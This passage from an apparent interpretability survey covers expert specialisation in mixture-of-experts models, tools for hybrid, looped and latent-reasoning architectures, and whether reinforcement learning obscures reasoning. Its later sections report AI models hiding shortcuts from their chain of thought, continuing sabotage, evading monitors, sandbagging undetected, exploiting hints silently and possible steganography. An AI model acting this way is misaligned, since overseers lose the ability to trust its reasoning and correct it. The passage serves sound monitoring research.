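If an expert had a single domain, its 20 entries should all fall into one cluster. They fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, while random assignment would give about 16.6. Experts are therefore more coherent than a random collection, but far from having one domain. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

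A single cluster is a demanding standard, because Java imports, Android apps and database keys might fall into three clusters even though a person would call all of them Java programming. So the average of 11 probably overstates how many unrelated jobs an expert has, though a looser standard would still separate C++ from spices.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. One is that superposition causes little interference when an expert handles topics that rarely appear together, such as herbs and C++ code. The argument that routing should reduce superposition depends on an expert's tokens being related, but routing may work better if it groups such unrelated topics.

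Load balancing may also contribute. If a small training batch contains mostly legal text, the load-balancing penalty still pushes the router to spread it over all the experts. If the next batch is mostly recipes, the router spreads those too, and every expert ends up with some of each. In a related explanation, Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that load balancing makes a router ignore whatever the tokens in its training data have in common. With small batches, what the tokens have in common changes from one batch to the next, which may stop the router from settling on useful distinctions.

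An expert's individual neurons could still be clear. One might respond to spices and another to preprocessor directives, each easy to describe. Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert with clear neurons and related input should have a clear job, but that doesn't follow if the input mixes unrelated topics. Even an expert with a single neuron may not be clear. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) judged about 15% of the experts in a small model built from single-neuron experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

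### Why one method scores above 0.8 and 0.31

Lasy and colleagues also wrote descriptions of experts, and tested whether an AI model could use them to predict when the router would choose each expert. Their method gives the describing model examples for 45 dictionary entries per expert, including cases where the entry was active but the router chose other experts. They compared it with a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to an expert, and with the method of Herbst and colleagues:

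| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The labelling method scored above 0.8 for most experts in the original study, but on OLMoE it did worse than a list of tokens. Much of this drop comes from differences in test design between the two studies.

Herbst and colleagues used ten passages that activated the expert and ten that didn't, so a judge who always answered yes would get an F1 score of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 that did and 85 that didn't, so the same strategy would score 0.26. A judge who was right about 80% of both kinds of passage would score 0.80 on the first test, finding 8 of the 10 activating passages and wrongly including 2 others. The same judge would score 0.55 on the second, finding 12 of the 15 and wrongly including 17 others.

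The choice of test passages also matters. Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on passages where the expert had an especially large effect, whereas Lasy and colleagues used any passage with a token that the router sent to the expert. A label can describe an expert's strongest effects well but miss most of the cases where the router uses that expert. For 19% of the experts in OLMoE, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

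RouterInterp's advantage over the other methods is more meaningful because all of them were evaluated on the same test. But it still leaves a lot of routing unexplained, and its descriptions get longer as they cover more features. A description that lists dozens of features is less convenient than a short one like "closes brackets in LaTeX".

### Subjects spread over mixed experts

A model often uses different experts for different subjects, which may seem strange if experts mix unrelated topics. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* by looking at the neurons inside the experts.

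Researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to six models' computations on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. The measure combines the neuron's activation, the length of its output vector and the weight the router gives its expert. They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each subject. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

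Part of this overlap comes from the router sending both samples to the same experts. The researchers therefore calculated how much overlap would remain if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the two samples also relied on the same neurons within those experts.

Neurons that were important for only one subject were spread unevenly over many experts. For a given subject, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of these neurons. Those experts also handled a larger share of that subject's tokens than of other subjects' tokens, by about 4 percentage points in one Qwen model and up to 26 in another.

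An expert can contain neurons for several subjects and still receive extra tokens from the subject with the most neurons in it. Studies of such an expert will correctly find specialisation if they compare how often each subject's tokens reach it, and a mixture if they examine what it does.

As with the mathematics solutions, the form of a text can change which parts of the model process it, even when the subject is similar. When the format changed from free text to multiple choice but the content was of the same kind, the two sets of important neurons overlapped by only 35% on average.

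Some of the variation is between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly experts respond to Hebrew and English in two models before any fine-tuning. About a quarter of experts in a Nemotron model showed a preference for one of the languages, against 56% in a Qwen model. The measure was the same for both, so the difference is real, and findings from one model may not apply to another. However, a preference for Hebrew doesn't make an expert a Hebrew specialist, because, as Lasy and colleagues point out, an expert that often handles one language can have many other roles.

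### Using the router to build better dictionaries

Researchers can use the router's choices without being able to explain them. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave every expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of 512 entries. When the router chooses an expert, the autoencoder searches only that expert's dictionary.

With 32 active entries per token, these dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. Other arrangements did less well:

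| Arrangement | Total entries | Entries searched per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 51.8% |
| One large dictionary per router rank | 65,536 | 65,536 | 48.1% |
| One small dictionary per router rank | 4,096 | 4,096 | 45.8% |
| One dictionary per expert, shuffled for each text | 65,536 | 4,096 | 38.7% |

An expert's router rank is its position among the chosen experts when they are ordered by router score. The large rank dictionaries explained less than the dictionaries for individual experts, even though they had the same total number of entries and searched 16 times as many. Shuffling the dictionaries between experts did the most damage, so the benefit depends on keeping each dictionary with its expert.

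Some of this advantage comes from the architecture. Each expert has 704 neurons, so its outputs can occupy at most a quarter of the stream's 2,816 dimensions. Knowing which expert ran therefore narrows the possible outputs even before the dictionary is trained. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how much this contributes to the advantage.

The result could ease one of the main problems with sparse autoencoders, which is that large models need large dictionaries. So far, though, searching fewer entries hasn't made training faster, and the experiment used only 10 million tokens. Bistras and Johnson also haven't tested whether people can interpret the entries.

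### Where researchers still disagree

Researchers don't yet know whether sparse routing makes neurons clearer or only makes them look clearer. They could test this by running tokens that the router sent to other experts through an expert's neurons. If the neurons still responded to one concept, training must have made them clear, but if they responded to many, they would only have looked clear because the router limited which tokens reached them. A fair comparison with dense models would also have to group the dense models' tokens in the same way and sample neurons at random, instead of keeping the best one for each concept.

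The other open question is how much of an expert's work its main theme covers. Zhuo and colleagues found experts with one dominant theme, while Lasy and colleagues found about 11 clusters per expert. One team looked at experts' outputs and the other at what leads the router to choose them. They also studied different models. The 32 experts in each layer of gpt-oss-20b divide up the same wide range of text as the 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so each may need to cover more topics. But OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and averaged almost as many clusters per expert as gpt-oss-20b, which suggests that the number of experts isn't the whole explanation.

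Running both methods on one model would show how much of the disagreement is real. Researchers would also need to weight each job by how often the expert does it and how much it changes the output, because a theme can dominate a list of features but account for little of the expert's work. They should run these tests on larger models too. Herbst and colleagues expect their findings to hold for DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar degree of sparse routing, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

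## Do tools made for standard transformers work on other architectures?

Probes, lenses and patching (copying activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another) have mostly worked on other architectures because they use the residual stream, which the newer designs keep. Researchers have had to rebuild tools for examining attention or a layer's memory, and the rebuilt versions have worked best on small models.

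The most relevant designs here are models that replace most of their attention layers with a compressed running state, models that run the same layers repeatedly, and models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers developed and tested interpretability methods mainly on transformers, so a poor result on another architecture may only mean that nobody has adapted the tool to it. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, rates 21 attention methods and related designs for interpretability, but acknowledges that the ratings mainly reflect which tools exist.

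### A running state in place of attention

Standard attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. State-space and linear-attention layers instead keep a fixed-size matrix, called the state, which each new token updates. In Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba, three quarters of the layers are of this kind and the rest use standard attention. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), this mix cuts the memory for stored keys and values to about a quarter.

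Qwen3.5's version, Gated DeltaNet, updates the state *S* with each token's key *k* and value *v*:

*S*ₜ = α*S*ₜ₋₁ + β*k*(*v* − *v̂*)

Here α is the fraction of the old state that the layer keeps, β is how strongly it writes, and *v̂* is what the faded state already returns for that key. The layer therefore writes only the correction. A later token reads the state by multiplying it by a query.

For example, suppose α and β are both 1, each value is a single number, and the keys for "mango", "cherry" and "plum" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

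| After storing | State | Reading for mango | Reading for cherry | Reading for plum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mango = 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| cherry = 3 | (5, 3) | 5 | 3 | 5.4 |
| plum = 10 | (7.76, 6.68) | 7.8 | 6.7 | 10 |

Storing "plum" changes the readings for the other two words because its key overlaps with theirs. The final state also doesn't show how much of the 7.8 came from each word. In standard attention, a researcher can look up how much weight a head gave each earlier token, but this layer never calculates such weights.

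Researchers can sometimes recover the information stored in a model's state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied small versions of Mamba, a state-space model, on an artificial recall task. The state looked meaningless at first, but projecting it onto the vocabulary revealed the stored pairs. Other researchers had already used the tuned lens on Mamba in 2024, according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026).

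### Probes, lenses and patching on hybrids

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested all three tools on Qwen3.6-27B, where 48 of the 64 layers keep a running state. Each prompt contained a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that assigned symbols to four of those languages. To answer with the right symbol, the model had to identify the passage's language itself.

A linear probe identified the language 58% to 81% of the time, depending on the question, compared with 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The Jacobian lens ranked the language's name higher when the question required it. But the lens poorly predicted what affected the answer. Three components shifted its readings by nearly the same amount, while their effects on the model's preference between answers differed sevenfold.

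For the patching test, Mazaheri replaced the residual stream near the end of the prompt with vectors from a prompt in another language. If the patch carried over the language, the model should look up the new language in its original table. At layers 39 and 42, it gave the answer from that lookup 30 to 40 percentage points more often than each of the other wrong answers. Patching also worked on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model from another family, at about the same relative depth (roughly 60% of the way through), but the effect was smaller, at 11 to 17 points.

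Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, patched the running-state layers themselves. They gave Qwen3.5 models a list of eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They copied in the output of a block of three running-state layers from a prompt that asked about a different key. In the 9-billion-parameter model, copying one block's output at the last token made the model answer the other prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases. The block forms the query that the next attention layer uses to find the right pair.

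Researchers could easily have missed this by removing parts instead. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from two older hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, found that the models then retrieved nothing, and concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a weaker effect in Qwen3.5, where removing attention raised the loss on recall questions by 5.3 and removing the running-state layers raised it by 1.5. These results show that retrieval needs attention, but not that attention alone is enough. When Zeng and colleagues removed only the first running-state layer, accuracy fell to 5% or less.

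Their comparison across sizes suggests that larger hybrids are harder to study:

| Model | Blocks to patch together | Answers redirected by patching | Accuracy with those blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 99% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 100% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 70% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 75% | 34% |

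In the 27-billion-parameter model, no single block could redirect the answer, so a researcher who patched one block at a time would have found nothing. Removing all five blocks didn't lower accuracy either, because other parts of the model compensated. The 35B-A3B model also splits its feed-forward blocks into experts, which may be why it doesn't fit the trend in the last column.

### A dictionary for the running state

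Sparse autoencoders for the residual stream needed no redesign for hybrid models. *Qwen-Scope* used the same training procedure for the standard Qwen3 models and the hybrid Qwen3.5 models. But these autoencoders describe only the vectors that pass between layers, not the state in which a layer stores information from earlier tokens.

Young (2026) rebuilt the sparse autoencoder for the recurrent state in *WriteSAE*. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's state is a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. An ordinary dictionary entry for it would need 16,384 numbers and could mix what several tokens had written. A single token's write is simpler because it is the outer product of two lists of 128 numbers. Young gave the dictionary entries the same form, so each needs only 256 numbers and can replace one write.

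Young tested the entries by replacing a token's write with the most active entry and comparing the effect on the model's output with the effect of deleting the write. The entry kept the output closer to normal than deletion did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested. This is a weak test, because an entry can beat deletion and still change the output a lot. In one layer, the typical disturbance to the output was 0.40 with the entry, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random entry.

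The simple form of the state also lets researchers predict how an entry will affect a later word's score:

change in score ≈ share of the write that survives × match with the later query × match with the word

If the layer keeps 90% of its state at each step, about 35% of a write remains after ten steps. The formula multiplies that share by the two match values, so matches of 2 and 3 would raise the word's score by about 0.35 × 2 × 3 = 2.1. For the eight entries tested, the formula typically explained 98% of the variation in the measured changes.

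The method transferred to another running-state model, Mamba-2-370M, where entries beat deletion 88.1% of the time, although the formula failed there. In Qwen3.5-4B, the entries did no better than chance on the replacement test, which Young attributes to the training objective. But Young could still change that model's output with a variant of the tool. Amplifying entries that were more active at sentence boundaries reduced the average number of line breaks in the generated text from 16.8 to 11.2. Under 1% of dictionary entries closely matched across training runs.

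It's less clear whether running-state models learn the same features as transformers. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of the dictionary entries for a small Mamba model match an entry for a small Pythia model. They counted a pair as a match if the tokens that activated both entries made up more than 35% of those that activated either. But they chose this threshold after seeing the scores, which ran from 23% to 41%, and didn't check how high unrelated entries would score. The 99.98% figure is therefore weak evidence that the two models learn the same features.

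### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Open examples include Huginn-3.5B and Ouro. Looping leaves fewer neurons to describe, but each neuron runs on every pass and may do something different each time, so a description that fits the first pass could be wrong for the fifth. An attribution graph would also need separate entries for each pass.

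*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) tested the standard tools on small looped models trained to follow a path. Each prompt listed, in shuffled order, the links between 16 numbered points in a ring and asked which point was a given number of steps from the start. Because every intermediate point on the path is known, the researchers could train probes to detect each one after every layer.

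On this task, a looped model that ran four layers eight times was easier to read than an ordinary model with 32 separate layers. In the looped model, the intermediate points usually became readable in order, at about one step per pass. Looped models with fewer passes than steps fitted several steps into one pass. The ordinary model solved the task only at a lower learning rate or with extra supervision. At the lower rate, a path of four steps stayed unreadable for 25 layers, and then all four points appeared between layers 26 and 30.

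Patching confirmed that the looped model used these points. When the researchers replaced its vectors partway through with those from a prompt with a different starting point, the model finished the other prompt's path. This worked every time from the second pass onwards in two of the three training runs, and from the sixth pass onwards in the other.

The logit lens was less reliable than probes, which found the steps in most training runs. It tracked every step in only one run for each number of passes. This may help explain why Lu and colleagues found little sign of step-by-step reasoning when they used the logit lens on Huginn in 2025. Sesodia and colleagues note that the earlier study didn't train probes, and that Huginn's developers varied the number of passes during training, which may have kept the model from learning a fixed pattern. Sesodia and colleagues' models had at most 26 million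 parameters and learned a single artificial task, so nobody knows whether such a clear sequence forms in a language model.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

When a standard model reasons in writing, it turns its last layer's vector into a word, and that word becomes the next input. Models trained with the Coconut or CODI method instead feed the vector itself back in as the next input, sometimes after a small extra network has adjusted it, and return to words only for the answer.

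A vector can carry far more information than a token. In Llama-3.2-1B, which researchers have trained with both methods, one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits. A vector of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 33,000 bits. The model surely uses much less than that, but when a vector replaces the token, a reader can no longer see everything that passes from the last layer back to the first.

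Losing written reasoning would be a loss even if every neuron were readable. Suppose researchers could see that neurons for "deadline", "failing test" and "delete" were active while an agent planned its work. They would still have to work out how the model connected them, perhaps over hundreds of steps. The connection may be stated in written reasoning, for instance that deleting the failing test would let the agent meet the deadline. A person or another AI model can read that without special tools.

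Written reasoning also gives researchers separate evidence to compare with what they find inside the model, though it can be incomplete or misleading. If a model writes that it is fixing a bug while its neurons suggest it is hiding one, the mismatch is a warning. If the model reasoned in vectors instead, researchers would have no text to check their reading of the activations against.

### What researchers have recovered from the vectors

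Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with Coconut and CODI, using six reasoning vectors per problem. They first checked whether the models needed the vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any, which casts doubt on earlier claims that the models use the vectors to search through many possible solutions.

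The models did need the vectors for arithmetic word problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens approach to convert each vector into its ten most likely tokens, then looked among them for the steps of a known solution. One problem asked how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The vectors gave 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

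Across the four models, the researchers found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of correct answers, but in only 24% to 36% of wrong ones. Solutions from other problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so the token lists weren't simply long enough to contain any solution. The researchers counted numbers from the question as part of a solution. Without this allowance, the figure fell to 8% to 17% for three of the models, because their vectors held the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them.

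A monitor wouldn't have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the reasoning without it. They guessed which calculation could have produced each number, then changed a number in the question and checked whether the vector's number changed to match. In GPT-2 with Coconut, this recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. These percentages were up to 49 points lower in Llama with Coconut, but differed by no more than 8 points between the two CODI models, so results from two model sizes don't establish a trend.

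A model's reasoning may be harder to decode on longer problems. Liang and Pan studied CODI in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026). According to the summary in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), they found that the model stored the intermediate results of short chains but relied on compression and shortcuts for longer ones. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) extended such tests to models with up to 8 billion parameters and reported that the vectors carry meaningful steps that researchers can steer.

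These results may depend on how developers train the models. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their vectors resemble written steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) points out that nothing in Coconut's training ties a vector to a particular meaning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may fail on a model that learns to reason in vectors during pretraining, with no written steps to imitate.

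### What frontier laboratories are known to use

Zeng and colleagues list several open hybrids besides Qwen3.5, including IBM's Granite 4.0, Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders don't know whether those models use a running state or repeated layers. Coconut and CODI remain research methods, and no leading laboratory is publicly known to have released a model that reasons this way.

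Hybrids save memory on long texts, which gives developers a clear reason to build them. The case for reasoning in vectors is weaker so far. On the arithmetic problems, Llama-3.2-1B got 59% right with written reasoning, 56% with CODI and 36% with Coconut. But CODI needed fewer than half as many steps as written reasoning, which could appeal to a company whose models write thousands of tokens per answer.

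## Does reinforcement learning make a model's reasoning harder to see?

The newest frontier models reveal less in their written reasoning than their predecessors did, but it's unclear how much of the decline comes from reinforcement learning. Researchers know less about how this training changes a model's internals. Most of the evidence suggests that later training repurposes existing neurons and features, which would leave them readable.

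A model's text can become less informative while its neurons stay as readable as before, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

### How learning from rewards works

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in existing text more probable, so every token provides a training signal. Because people wrote most of the text, the model learns to explain things roughly as people do.

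In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and a grader scores the result. A model might attempt a mathematics problem eight times and get a score of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. A common method then changes the weights, for each attempt, in proportion to

(score − average score) × Σ ∇ log *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token *t* of the attempt, and ∇ log *p*ₜ is the change to the weights that would raise that probability fastest. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a strength of 0.25, whether the token is part of the reasoning or the answer.

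This formula doesn't reward reasoning for being true or readable, so if a correct attempt skips steps or gives a false account of how the model got there, training reinforces that too. But the formula doesn't reward concealment either. On hard problems, the model may need to write out intermediate results to reach the answer, and training would then tend to keep them in the text.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning harder to see if the grader scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose the grader deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as looking up the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and either change raises the score by the same amount.

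Reinforcement learning could also make a model's internals harder to interpret, because rewards can teach strategies that no person has written down, and these might require unfamiliar features. But it may change the internals less than pretraining does. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, even for an attempt that runs to 10,000 tokens, while pretraining on 10,000 tokens gives 10,000 corrections. It's also easier to strengthen an ability than to create one. For example, if training compares each attempt's score with the average and all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

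### Penalising what a model writes

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to Gemini 4's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

OpenAI had already produced a similar effect on purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one AI model monitor another's reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. This caught far more cheating than monitoring the second model's actions alone. They then made the monitor's assessment part of that model's training reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, it kept cheating and stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning.

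In roughly 8% of the reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic accidentally gave the code that calculated rewards access to the chain of thought, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference this made.

Mythos Preview's outputs sometimes departed from its written reasoning. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which the model took over a partly completed task whose earlier steps included small actions that compromised research. A later version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it did continue, its outputs were much more likely than those of the other two models to depart from its written reasoning. The accident may have caused this, but the test can't show that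 it did, because the three models differ in many other ways.

### When the grader sees only the answer

Most developers try to avoid grading the reasoning, so the effect of reinforcement learning on ungraded reasoning matters more. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, found that more reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability, even in the frontier models of the time. Monitorability is how well someone reading the reasoning can predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

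A model's written reasoning can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model had used them to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in only 25% of those cases. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made a model mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

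The same researchers trained models in environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Training had not penalized them for mentioning it. A model that has learned to pick the hinted answer can do so without writing anything down, so the models may have done no reasoning about the hint that the text could have shown.

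When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the important steps should appear in the text. But a model may be able to take an easy shortcut without writing it down, so the absence of a shortcut from the text is little evidence that the model didn't take one.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting internal monitors.

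Astra also has more control over what it writes. Researchers usually measure this by asking a model to solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while thinking about a genetics question. Forkast, a news site, reports that the score rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Forkast calls this an improvement, but it is a problem for monitoring because a model that can leave out a harmless word on request may also be able to leave out a revealing one.

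This jump is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning alone. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that larger models had more control over their reasoning, but that control fell with more reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. If the same pattern held at OpenAI, more reinforcement learning should have lowered Astra's score, so something else must have raised it.

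One possible explanation is the architecture. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing each token, like the looped models in the previous section. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this. If Forkast is right, Astra can do more computation before each token, which could make its text less informative about its reasoning, however OpenAI trained it.

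OpenAI stresses that its findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a monitor's flags measure both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. Here is a hypothetical case in which most of the drop comes from the monitor:

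| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of misbehaviour | 100 | 80 |
| Share the monitor catches | 80% | 50% |
| Flags | 80 | 40 |

Flags for misbehaviour could fall by half while misbehaviour itself falls by only a fifth. To rule this out, OpenAI would need a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as checking which files the model changed. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* raises a similar worry, that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

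The same commentary questions OpenAI's evidence on steganography, which here means hiding reasoning inside text that looks ordinary. OpenAI found no sign of it and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. That conclusion follows if models can't hide reasoning this way, because they would then have to either show it or do without it. But successful steganography would look like ordinary text, so failing to find it is weaker evidence of its absence than it would be for most other behaviours.

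Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that the model can solve more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could. This doesn't require concealment. A person who gets better at mental arithmetic also writes fewer intermediate steps, so a teacher who relies on those steps learns less about how the person works. The finding also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, the model most people can use, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

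Both companies report a change in the same direction, but neither comparison isolates reinforcement learning, because successive models also differ in size, data and possibly architecture. Guan and colleagues measured models at different stages of training, which is a better test, and found little harm, though their models predate Astra.

### Looking inside when the text is silent

Interpretability tools still seem to work on these models, which suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't made their internals unreadable as well. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic found training cases in which Mythos Preview's internals showed reasoning about how a grader would score its work, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning. At least one case involved deliberate concealment.

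Anthropic now looks inside its models as part of its safety audits. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts link this awareness to a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

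| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures show that Anthropic's tools still pick up something in its strongest models, but not how accurate the readings are. Cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A readout can be connected to a choice the model would have made anyway. A more direct check would be to suppress the internal sign of test awareness and rerun the scenario.

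Even if a model's internals stay readable, losing the written reasoning makes them more work to interpret, because researchers can no longer start tracing from a written step. If a model does five steps before its first word, a researcher has to find all five in the activations of a single pass, where nothing marks where one step ends and the next begins. Each explanation then takes more effort, even though the share of neurons that people can describe stays the same. Models that reason in internal vectors would increase that effort further.

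### How many weights change?

One way to estimate how much reinforcement learning alters a model's internals is to compare its weights before and after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for ten language models and seven training algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Only 5% to 30% of the weights changed appreciably. When they trained only those weights, the resulting model performed as well as the fully trained one and had almost identical weights.

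The changed weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, so a researcher may not be able to find the new behaviour in one small part of the network. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights for each of the two sums it computes from the residual stream. If a fifth of the weights changed, and they were spread evenly, each sum would have about 820 altered weights, and almost every neuron would be slightly different.

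The count may also miss many small changes. Models often store weights in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, so a change of 0.00003 disappears when the weight is rounded. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the apparent sparsity is partly an artefact of this rounding. According to the paper, reinforcement learning favours certain regions of the weights and avoids the directions that matter most to the pretrained model, and rounding hides the small updates outside those regions.

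Both accounts suggest that reinforcement learning preserves most of the structure that pretraining built, but neither measures interpretability. Many tiny changes could leave every neuron's meaning intact, while a few large ones could make an important circuit do something new, so researchers have to compare what the model's parts do before and after reinforcement learning.

### Old features put to new uses

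Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write something like "wait", and go back to fix a mistake. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied where this behavior, called backtracking, comes from in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They found a direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a model without reasoning training, and added it to the activations of both that model and a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The reasoning model began to backtrack, but the original Llama did not.

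The direction therefore existed before the training, and the training connected it to a new behaviour. Existing descriptions of a base model's features may still apply after such training, but the circuits don't carry over in the same way. The direction doesn't cause backtracking in the base model, so testing it only there would have missed that it does in the reasoning model.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), researchers steered a base model without changing its weights, by pushing its activations along directions for particular reasoning steps at suitable moments. In the best case, this closed 91% of the accuracy gap between the base model and a reasoning model while steering only 12% of tokens. If the base model had scored 50% and the reasoning model 90%, the steered model would have scored about 86%.

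If that holds generally, much of what reasoning training teaches a model is when to use abilities it already has. However, 91% is the best result, not the typical one, and the tests used mathematics problems that are easy by current standards. New abilities could account for some of the remaining gap. In addition, the DeepSeek model in the backtracking study learned by imitating text from a stronger model, and only the stronger model had learned from rewards.

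### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

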